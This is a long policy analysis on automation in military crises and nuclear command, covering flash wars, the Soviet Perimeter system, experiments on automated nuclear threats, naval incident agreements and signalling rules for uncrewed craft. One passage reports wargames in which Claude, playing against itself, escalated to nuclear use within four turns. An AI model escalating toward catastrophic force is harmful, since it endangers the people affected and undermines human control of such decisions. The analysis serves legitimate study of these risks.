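Competition makes it harder for states to keep tight control over nuclear launches. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article for the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how leaders might fear losing a fast conventional war before they had time to think. They could then adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack or letting lower-ranking commanders launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*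 (2026) cites Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* on the possibility that automated launch would appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Johnson also thinks that software designed to treat opponents as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

No flash war has ever happened, probably partly because rival militaries' automatic weapons rarely come within range of each other, whereas trading programs interact all day. This lack of contact also means that nobody has much experience of how a flash war would begin.

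### Where automation may make a crisis safer

The case for delegation is strongest in missile defence. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 25 kilometres in about 25 seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun used as a ship's last defence, can find and shoot such missiles by itself if the crew allows it. Leys points out that waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. Firing by mistake over empty sea may only waste ammunition, but near an airport it could kill a planeload of passengers.

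Automation can also give people more time to decide. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have longer to think and would rely less on snap judgments. This helps only if the military gives the extra minutes to its leaders instead of using them to launch faster.

The software also has to be right, and there are no recordings of nuclear attacks to train it on. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts how Soviet officials fed it selective data that mostly confirmed their belief in American aggressiveness. Its biased output contributed to the scare of November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

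A third argument is that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew, as Lin-Greenberg found in his wargames. Leys notes that Americans were outraged when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 but hardly reacted when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December. Like Lin-Greenberg, he expects uncrewed patrols to make crises more likely but less dangerous.

A paper published by The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that uncrewed aircraft create a moral hazard, because commanders take bigger risks when none of their own people can die. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian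 missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel hit air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened.

These cases also fit Lin-Greenberg's finding fairly well. The American response in 2019 avoided airstrikes, and the second, wider round of Israeli strikes in 2018 came after the loss of a crewed jet. The disagreement is partly about whether drones reduce the risk of each incident enough to offset the extra incidents they lead to. Suppose crewed patrols lead to ten incidents a year, each with a 2% chance of serious escalation. If drones cut that chance to 0.5% but make both sides more willing to risk incidents, so that there are 40 a year, the yearly risk stays at about 18%. Nobody knows the real figures. Most of this evidence also concerns drones that people fly by remote control, so it doesn't show what happens when no person is in charge.

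Leys suggests another advantage. A government looking for a way out of a crisis could accept that a rival's weapon had malfunctioned. He writes that "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb". This conflicts with the research *Just Security* cites, in which experts forgave machines' errors less readily than people's. Whether the injured government accepts the explanation may depend on whether it wanted to retaliate anyway.

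### Threats that nobody can call off

The commitment argument goes back to Schelling and the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear-armed rival may well doubt that any government would carry out a threat against it, because doing so would probably bring about that government's own destruction. A computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to, so handing it the decision, like throwing out the steering wheel, should make the threat more believable and raise p, the rival's estimate of the chance of punishment.

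Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together, one of whom wants the other to give in. A threat to jump is not believable, but the climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. With automated weapons, this kind of threat works partly because the machine might go wrong, whereas the driver's threat depends on the machine reliably doing what its owner announced.

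Leys applies the argument to Korea, where American soldiers near the border make the promise to defend South Korea believable, as the garrison did in West Berlin. Robots cannot do this, so if Washington replaced the soldiers with robots, it could try to make the promise believable again by programming them to strike North Korea automatically once enough of its troops had crossed the border. South Korea would still worry that Washington might call the robots off, so they would have to cut their own communications before striking. A large military exercise or a software fault might then start a war that nobody could stop.

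### What the Soviet Perimeter system automated

Perimeter, the Soviet launch system known as Dead Hand, was much less automated than its reputation suggests. The Soviets built it because they feared an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

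| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Enabling a launch in a crisis | Soviet leaders, by sending a "preliminary command" |
| Detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors |
| Checking whether the leadership was still reachable | An automatic check of communications links |
| Deciding to launch | Duty officers in a protected bunker |
| Sending the order to the missiles | Special rockets that transmitted it directly to the silos |

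Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. A preliminary command removed that obstacle but did not itself order a launch. The bunker could act only after confirming nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

In one extreme situation, Perimeter therefore removed the country's leaders from the launch decision but kept other people in it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise distinguishes the real system from the fully automatic doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much freedom the duty officers had, and Horowitz notes disagreement over whether the system was ever fully deployed.

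Soviet officials did discuss something closer to Schelling's steering wheel. Documents from the 1980s describe an automatic launch mode that Moscow would switch on during a period of threat, telling the United States it had done so. Podvig reports that the idea did not get enough support from the leadership and that the system never operated this way. This is good evidence for Reiter's view that governments avoid tying their own hands, since the Soviet Union had the technology, a frightening opponent and a worked-out proposal.

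Two of Perimeter's builders gave a different reason for it in an interview with *Wired*, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If retaliation was certain even after Moscow's destruction, the leaders didn't need to rush to launch on a doubtful warning. In the inequality, this kind of automation lowers L, the loss from waiting. The logic is sound, though the builders had an obvious interest in presenting their work favorably.

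Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders while it was secret, but it could deter Americans only if they knew about it, and Moscow didn't tell them. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had helped to perfect the system, passed details to the American researcher Bruce Blair in the early 1990s. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret had been "utter stupidity".

Even a system with officers in the bunker could go wrong. In one of the three main scenarios in a RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war, Dead Hand falsely indicates an attack. There is no public record of such a false indication.

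### Testing automated threats on British politicians

The best experimental evidence on whether automation makes threats more believable comes from Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin then warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The researchers compared three versions of this warning:

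- an ambiguous threat, which did not mention nuclear weapons
- an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries, with Putin still in control
- the same explicit threat, but with an AI system set to launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

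The three samples were 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones. The MPs read all three threats, which makes small differences easier to detect in a small group. The second and third studies left out a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the effect.

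| Automated threat compared with explicit threat under human control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
| **Support for intervening anyway** | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| **Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO holds back** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

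Only respondents in the first sample found the automated threat both more believable and more persuasive. Those in the second found it only more believable, and the MPs found it only more persuasive. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In a less careful summary for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they write, without separating the three groups, that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down.

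The result for MPs matters most, because they are closest to the people who would decide. Nine points in a group of 117 is about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither.

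Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon was 35% after the ambiguous threat and 56% after an explicit one. Support for defending Estonia with missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. A government that wanted to frighten NATO could get much of the benefit of automation by making an explicit threat instead.

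Explicit threats also caused a backlash. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to cause a worse backlash than explicit threats under human control, but found no significant difference. They think the reaction to any explicit nuclear threat was already so strong that it could hardly grow. If so, a reckless leader who had already decided to make a nuclear threat would provoke little additional backlash abroad by automating it.

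### Why the commitment can fail

The experiment assumed away the hardest part of making such a threat, because it told participants that the machine was on. A real opponent would have to guess. Suppose it thinks that the leader would carry out the threat with a probability of 40% and that an active machine would do so with a probability of 95%. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the machine is on, its overall estimate is

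0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51

The threat becomes more believable, but by much less than the 95% suggests. If the owner keeps the machine secret, the estimate stays at 40%, and the owner takes on all the machine's risks without any added deterrence.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable through a demonstration, public statements or private messages. Each has drawbacks. A demonstration might show an enemy which sensors to fool, and a statement proves little because anyone can make one. An opponent could also suspect that the government had kept a hidden off switch, because most sensible governments would want one.

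The machine must also recognise the red line correctly. An opponent gains nothing by holding back if the machine may attack anyway. Let p be the chance of punishment if the opponent crosses the line, and f the chance of punishment if it does not. Deterrence then requires

(p − f) × C > G

In the experiments, automation did not widen the gap between p and f. Automation raised the first public sample's estimate of deliberate nuclear use by 12.3 points and its estimate of accidental use by slightly more. Among MPs, the gap was about 12 points when Putin was in control and 11 when the machine was. By this logic, automation should not have made anyone more willing to back down. Participants may have been more frightened, or may not have compared the two risks in this way. A government that feared an accidental launch whatever it did would have a motive to attack the machine before it could act.

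Leys gives a hypothetical example of the same problem at sea. The United States orders autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. The two countries agree to a ceasefire, but a submarine that never got the message sinks a Chinese cruiser. China leaves the talks, because an opponent will not stop fighting in return for a promise that the other side cannot keep.

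Finally, both sides may commit themselves irreversibly to their threats. In Payne's nuclear games, each side had the most reason to believe the other's threats when Claude played against itself. That game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, making it one of the fastest in the tournament. Payne calls this a "credibility trap". It was a single game under rules that rewarded escalation, but it illustrates that a side that believes a threat does not always back down.

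### Whether technology is the main problem

Horowitz, who ran the experiments with Schwartz, nevertheless doubts that militaries will hand such decisions to machines. He says that militaries want their weapons to work, like to keep control of them and find software hard to validate, and that leaders prefer not to commit themselves in advance. His doubts are compatible with the experiments, since automation could make threats more effective and still be too dangerous for most leaders to want.

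Horowitz expects the risk to change as users learn. At first they trust a new technology too much. After accidents or disappointments they may trust it too little, as Union generals in the American Civil War did when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. Eventually their trust comes closer to matching how well the technology works. For nuclear systems, the first stage is the most dangerous, and he thinks training could shorten it.

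Horowitz thinks a country's willingness to risk automation depends most on how sure it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident country has little reason to take that risk. Countries with weaker forces, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted, and Russia has already announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. His account is a prediction, and he concedes that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

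In *Disrupting Deterrence*, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues at RAND used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They assessed eight emerging technologies, mainly by reviewing existing research and tracing how each might affect deterrence. They concluded that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence but is not its main cause. A modest improvement in capability is rarely decisive. For example, a government that badly wants an island will look for a way to take it even if it has no drones.

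But they make an exception for interactions between several forms of automation, which they judge to carry "very significant risks", especially for stability. Reassuring findings about individual technologies are therefore weak evidence about what happens when two automated forces meet.

### What Chinese scholars worry about

Chinese writers share many of these concerns but tend to focus on whether China's nuclear forces could survive a first strike. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They argued that AI could destabilise a nuclear rivalry even if it could not find every missile, because making retaliation look less certain would be enough. Chinese and Russian experts already feared that the United States would learn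 to track their mobile launchers. A side that felt exposed might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

Horowitz doubts that tracking will work so well. An attacker would have to locate launchers across a huge country, pass on their positions and hit them all before they moved. But Chen and Zhu's argument depends on fear of such an attack, and a government could feel that fear even if the technology did not work.

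Chen and Zhu suggested that the defender could attack or deceive the enemy's sensors, and recognised that this could cause accidental escalation. Their proposal resembles Geist's fog-of-war machines and has the same drawback.

Some Chinese writing is more optimistic. Chen and Zhu also thought that better reconnaissance could give suspicious governments more reliable information about each other, and an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable. The scholar Lu Chuanying is more worried, and argues that leaders may doubt a system's conclusions in an emergency if they can't see how it reached them.

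Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Many of the writers thought their own military faced serious technical obstacles to using AI. American planners who assume that China trusts its machines completely may therefore be wrong.

These writers may not be describing military policy, and they often draw on American research, so their agreement with Western experts is weaker evidence than it looks. China's official language is also ambiguous. In a 2024 statement with the United States, China endorsed human control over nuclear launches, but in its 2025 arms-control paper it referred only to control over "relevant weapon systems".

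### Comparing functions

Disagreement shrinks when militaries ask about particular functions instead of automation in general. The ratings below are judgments, and local conditions could change them.

| Function | How fast it must happen | Can people undo it? | Cost of a false alarm | Reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking hostile network traffic** | Under a second | Yes | Usually low | Automatic |
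| **Detecting a missile launch and alerting staff** | Seconds | Yes | Low if people check before acting | Automatic |
| **Shooting down a missile near a ship or base** | Seconds | No | Low over empty sea, very high near air routes | Automatic under supervision, where missiles are likely and airliners are not |
| **Jamming a ship's radar** | Seconds if a missile is in flight, otherwise minutes | Yes, but the ship may already have responded | High in a crisis | Automatic only after a missile launch |
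| **Counterattacking a rival's network** | Usually hours or longer | Partly | High, especially if someone has framed the rival | A person approves |
| **Putting forces on higher alert** | Minutes to hours | Partly, since the rival may have noticed | High in a crisis | A person approves |
| **Striking a crewed ship or a base** | Minutes to days | No | Very high | A person approves |
| **Launching nuclear weapons** | Minutes, or much longer if enough weapons can survive an attack | No | Catastrophic | National leaders decide |

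The speed column should record how soon a delay would cause harm, which may be much later than when the machine could act. The patrol aircraft at the reef can jam a radar five seconds after the beam reaches it, but waiting another minute would do it little harm until the frigate fires a missile.

Militaries can also give people more time to decide by building forces that can survive an attack. Soviet planners expected only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers to survive an American attack, according to Podvig, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A military that can retaliate after being attacked risks less by waiting for proof of an attack, so it has less reason to automate launch. Tougher silos, harder-to-find launchers and backup communications may therefore do more than better software to keep people in charge.

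Rating each function separately can hide the danger of connecting them. Automatic detection is fairly safe when it only notifies an officer. If it also puts missile forces on alert, the military should treat the two as one function and apply the stricter setting.

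## Agreed signals and rules between rival militaries

A military can decide what its machines may do, but not how a rival will interpret their actions. The captain at the reef used a fire-control radar as a warning, and the patrol aircraft's software treated the beam as a threat to answer. The two navies might have prevented this by agreeing beforehand on a radio phrase that means "keep your distance" and on pointing these radars only when about to shoot. The captain would then have had a clear way to warn the aircraft.

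As a hypothetical example, suppose ships point fire-control radars at a rival's aircraft 100 times a year, 98 times as a warning and twice because they are about to fire. Software that treats every beam as an attack will be wrong 98 times. If the agreement replaces 90 of those warnings with radio calls, the software will be wrong only eight times a year. But two of the ten remaining beams will be real attacks, so the chance that any one beam means an attack will rise from 2% to 20%.

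An agreed rule makes misreadings rarer but also makes each breach more alarming. The added alarm is useful if the breach is deliberate. If the breach is an accident, or a captain never learned the rule, the other side has more reason to assume hostile intent than it would without the rule. The agreement therefore needs a quick way for each side to ask the other what happened.

### The naval and military precedents

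In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The destroyer USS *Walker* hit Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It forbids ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships, and from shining searchlights on their bridges. Pilots may not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Captains use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

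A navy that thinks the other side broke a rule complains to the other's naval attaché, and officers review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts were breaking down. Naval officers ran them with little publicity, so neither government had to defend its captains to voters or rivals at home.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), treat the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model because it is widely believed to have reduced the danger of unintended escalation. That belief is reasonable, though US-Soviet relations were also improving at the time and nobody can say how many collisions the rules prevented. The rules did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships off Crimea because the governments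 disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covered American and Soviet forces on land and in the air as well as at sea. It dealt with straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering forces in zones both sides had designated for special caution, and harmful interference with command networks. The rule on interference is the closest precedent for the jamming at the reef. A unit that detects interference may tell the other side's forces that it suspects them, and if they find they are the cause, they must stop quickly. The reef's reaction rules call for a counter-move instead of this inquiry.

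In 2014, 21 navies, including those of China, Japan and the United States, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It advises commanders not to aim fire-control radars at ships or aircraft they encounter, and gives them a short vocabulary for radio calls. In the 2018 radar dispute, Japan cited the code against South Korea, which had also adopted it. South Korea disputed only the facts, and the code has no procedure for resolving factual disputes.

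Newer agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed their own rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents have continued. India and China had agreements about conduct on their disputed border, yet their soldiers fought there in 2020. Both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, as the agreements required, which probably kept the death toll down. Soldiers could obey that rule and still fight with clubs and stones, but an armed drone may have no option between a radio call and a missile unless its designers add one.

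None of these rules fits uncrewed craft well. The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and counts only manned aircraft, so it would not cover the patrol aircraft at the reef even if the two rivals had signed it. Its rules also rely on human judgment. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the final text requires captains to stay well clear and leaves the distance to them, so anyone programming an uncrewed ship has to choose a number themselves.

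### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to fill this gap. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet, have each side share information before sending them into disputed areas, and give the two militaries a way to consult when something goes wrong. They model it on the 1972 agreement and on prize law, the rules that European states developed for warships and privateers. Those ships spent months out of contact with their governments, so states agreed in advance which vessels the ships could attack and how they had to treat the crews.

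The proposal's main strength is that outsiders can check compliance, because a rival can track a boat by radar and see whether it kept its distance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* why this is rare for AI. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software. Even if a government handed over its code, experts could not yet agree on what a neural network would do in a crisis.

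A military gains most from breaking a rule when its weapons work badly under that rule. Prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire. Compliance collapsed in the First World War because attacking while submerged gave too great an advantage. The same could happen to a rule that requires drone swarms to signal their presence, since swarms are most useful when they arrive undetected. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that leave the violator worse off. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

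Nations could also ban autonomous craft from some areas, such as airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. Other countries can usually spot a surface vessel or an aircraft that breaks the ban, but underwater drones are much harder to detect. A country gains by cheating if its drones' presence strengthens a territorial claim. The reef is a good candidate for a ban, but one would be hard to negotiate there because withdrawing the aircraft might look like giving up the claim.

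### Marking craft and declaring how they behave

Under a marking system, militaries would use paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show others how autonomous a craft is. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The opponent can see that those missiles are there, but couldn't tell from a light meaning "autonomous" whether the software actually is.

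Owners would be tempted to mark their boats falsely. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that attackers expect less retaliation for destroying a drone than a crewed aircraft, so an owner might mark an empty boat as crewed to protect it. An owner who wants to frighten others away might mark a remotely controlled boat as one that fires automatically. A boat can also change modes during a patrol. CNAS adds that even honest markings could mislead, because operators have sometimes misunderstood the automatic functions of their own systems. A foreign observer would know much less about those functions than the operators do.

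It is more useful for a government to declare how a craft will behave than what kind of craft it is. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a government announcing that its autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon. If every country adopted this rule and its craft never fired first, no exchange of fire could start by design. A government can make such a declaration without a treaty.

This works only if a side can absorb the first hit. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, the first salvo might destroy the other side's whole swarm, so a side that shoots first could win the encounter, and its rival would learn of the breach too late to respond. The parties also have to define "fire", because the two sides at the reef would disagree about whether jamming counts.

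A declared keep-out distance avoids some of that vagueness, since both sides can measure it. But an opponent then knows exactly how close it can come without consequences. A country that wants to wear down its neighbour could park boats just outside the limit for months without breaking any rule.

### Notice of tests, and hotlines

Advance notice stops a rival from mistaking a test for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. Similar rules could cover trials of autonomous fleets. Other countries could see whether a fleet kept to the announced time and place, but not which software it was running. The danger is that a government could use an announced test to hide preparations for an attack, as Egypt used its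 exercises in 1973.

Militaries could also publish how they test such systems without revealing the results. CNAS points out that if this teaches a rival to test better, the rival's weapons will cause fewer accidents but also fight better. A government therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about an enemy's weapons being reliable or unreliable.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the first hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets leaders ask about an event and explain it, but a caller's claim that an attack was an accident proves little, as it would have in Payne's games. Technical records could help support such a claim if the two sides had agreed beforehand which ones to exchange. Each side can easily tell whether the other answers a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon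 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Hotlines are also limited by their speed. Even if a call takes only ten minutes to arrange, which is quick for diplomacy, two systems that exchange moves every ten seconds would complete 60 rounds in that time. A hotline can therefore help only if something else has slowed or stopped the exchange first.

### Limits on automation in nuclear command

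Nuclear powers could agree that a person must decide every launch. Such a pledge would rule out fully automatic systems and prevent a malfunction from starting a nuclear war without a human decision. A malfunction could still mislead the person who decides.

Weaker nuclear powers would have the strongest motive to cheat, since they are the most tempted by automatic launch. Horowitz and Scharre also see a risk in honest compliance, because a country without automatic retaliation might be quicker to launch on a doubtful warning. But they think cheating would do the other signatories little harm, since most governments would sign only if they already kept people in charge.

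Other countries can't verify a pledge not to automate nuclear launch, because a modern version of the Soviet Perimeter system could be a small amount of code in a bunker. A government that automates launch to frighten its rivals has to tell them, which reveals that it broke the pledge. But a government can keep the system secret if its purpose is to reassure its own leaders, as Perimeter's builders said theirs was.

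Horowitz and Scharre also discuss banning uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. In 2021 they knew of no country that had any, so countries would have given up little by agreeing to a ban then. A ban would be somewhat easier to monitor than a rule about launch decisions, because satellites can photograph aircraft and submarines in port, though the images don't always show what weapons are aboard or whether there is a crew.

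### Two uncrewed boats and a declared distance

Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, send uncrewed patrol boats into the same strait. Both have declared the same rule:

- Within 5 kilometres of the other side's boat, a boat broadcasts a "passing" signal with its position, course and speed.
- It stays at least 1,000 metres away.
- A boat may jam or fire a warning shot at one that comes within 2,000 metres without the signal, or within 1,000 metres with it.

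In the honest case, the boats approach each other head-on, each travelling at 10 metres per second, about 20 knots. They exchange signals when they are 5 kilometres apart, and each turns 15 degrees to its right. After a little over three minutes, their tracks are 1,000 metres apart, and the boats still have more than a kilometre to close between them before they draw level. They then straighten out and pass. Neither has to guess what the other intends, because the rule specifies what the turn means.

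Designers still need to allow for measurement error. If a boat aims to pass at exactly the agreed minimum of 1,000 metres, and the other boat's radar is equally likely to read slightly high or slightly low, the first boat will appear to break the rule about half the time. Each boat should aim for perhaps 1,100 metres, and the software should treat a reading of 990 as compliant.

In the dishonest case, Red's boat carries explosives. It broadcasts "passing" and reports a course that would take it clear of Blue. At 2,000 metres it turns towards Blue and accelerates to 20 metres per second, so the gap closes at 30 metres per second.

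| What Red does | When Blue may respond | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | At 2,000 metres | 67 seconds |
| Sends a false signal, and Blue trusts it until Red breaks the distance limit | At 1,000 metres | 33 seconds |
| Sends a false signal, and Blue notices within ten seconds that Red's real course doesn't match | At 1,700 metres | 57 seconds |

The false signal gains Red 33 seconds at most, because even a boat sending the right signal may not come closer than 1,000 metres, and Blue measures that distance with its own radar. If the rule had allowed any boat with the right signal to come alongside, Red could have done so just by faking the signal.

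Allowing Blue to respond to a mismatch recovers most of the lost time, as the last row of the table shows, but it adds a new way to fail. If someone jams or spoofs a boat's satellite navigation, the boat will broadcast a false position, and Blue would wrongly treat the mismatch as deliberate deception.

A third party could also fake the signal. Someone on a fishing boat could broadcast it as if from a Red vessel 800 metres from Blue when no vessel is there, much as someone faked the tracks of warships near Sevastopol in 2021. Blue's software could detect the fake by checking whether its own radar shows a vessel at that position.

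How many lies should Blue put up with before it stops honouring the signal? The earlier inequality for automatic responses applies here too. With q as the share of signals that are false, L as the loss from trusting a false one, and H as the harm from firing on an honest boat, Blue should keep trusting while

q < H / (H + L)

Shooting at an innocent boat in a crisis could start a war, so H is 20 in this example. If Blue stands to lose only a cheap uncrewed boat, with L at 1, it should honour the signal even if 95% of signals are false. If the signal lets boats approach a crewed destroyer, with L at 200, Blue should honour it only if no more than about 9% are false. This is a good argument for making uncrewed craft slower to fire than crewed ships. The real limits are lower, because the formula leaves out the harm of encouraging Red to send false signals again.

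### Signals that anyone can read and signals that nobody can forge

A signal prevents misreading only if everyone who might react to it can understand it. Fishing crews can understand lights, flags and open radio broadcasts as easily as navies can, but anyone can copy these signals.

Friendly forces use secret codes to guard against forged signals. A radar site sends an electronic challenge, and a friendly aircraft with the right key answers correctly. Rivals can't use this system with each other, because sharing the key would let each side pose as the other's forces.

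Digital signatures reduce the conflict between openness and security. The owner of a boat signs each message with a private key and publishes a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. The message isn't encrypted, so anyone can read it, and anyone with the public key can confirm who sent it. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this kind of check on their open navigation signal since 2025, so the technique is practical on a large scale.

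Signatures would defeat the forger on the fishing boat, but an enemy could still record a genuine message and replay it later or elsewhere, so each message must include the time and position, and receivers must reject old ones. If someone captured a boat and extracted its key, the owner would have to cancel the key and admit the loss to its rival. Small civilian vessels might lack the equipment to check signatures, and navies often don't want to broadcast a verified position.

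A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. Red's explosive boat could send a validly signed "passing" signal even if it planned to attack. The signature does make Red accountable, since Red can't later say that someone else sent the signal. That might deter a government that cares about its reputation, but not one that has already decided to start a war.

The distance is the most trustworthy part of the rule, because a boat 1,000 metres away can't ram anyone in the next few seconds, whatever its software does. Jervis would have called keeping that distance an index, because the behaviour itself limits what the boat can do. Pointing guns away from the other vessel works the same way, which may be one reason the 1972 agreement dealt with where weapons point. Rivals should therefore use physical behaviour for anything that could lead to the loss of a ship,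 and signals for the rest.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international agreement in force sets rules for how rival autonomous systems should behave towards each other. Governments have made general pledges about human control and responsible use, and set up several channels for talking.

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to train operators and test systems properly, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and Saalman reports that China and India have not endorsed it. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped this.

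A separate series of summits on responsible military AI produced a *Blueprint for Action* in 2024. By Saalman's count, 63 countries endorsed it, again without China or India. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also declined to sign the closing declaration.

American policy has also shifted at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three against. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. These resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that the few governments opposing new rules include major military powers.

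That power matters more in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The 128 member states instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law is enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

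Even a strong treaty from these talks might do little to keep machines from misreading each other, because the talks are mainly about the laws of war and human control over weapons that select and attack targets. A patrol aircraft that jams a radar, or a program that advises an admiral, could easily fall outside such a treaty.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other, though mostly in words. Their November 2024 statement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was the first of its kind between them, but it doesn't define control. It would arguably allow a system in which software detects an attack, assesses it and recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to approve the response. Saalman notes that it's hard to tell at which stages the principle would apply, because the two countries differ in how open they are about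 nuclear command.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in September 2026, where they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), while China's calls it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The missing definition of an "incident" matters more than the difference in names. An incident could be a weapon that fires by mistake or a commercial model that breaks into a foreign company's network, and different officials would have to respond to each. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

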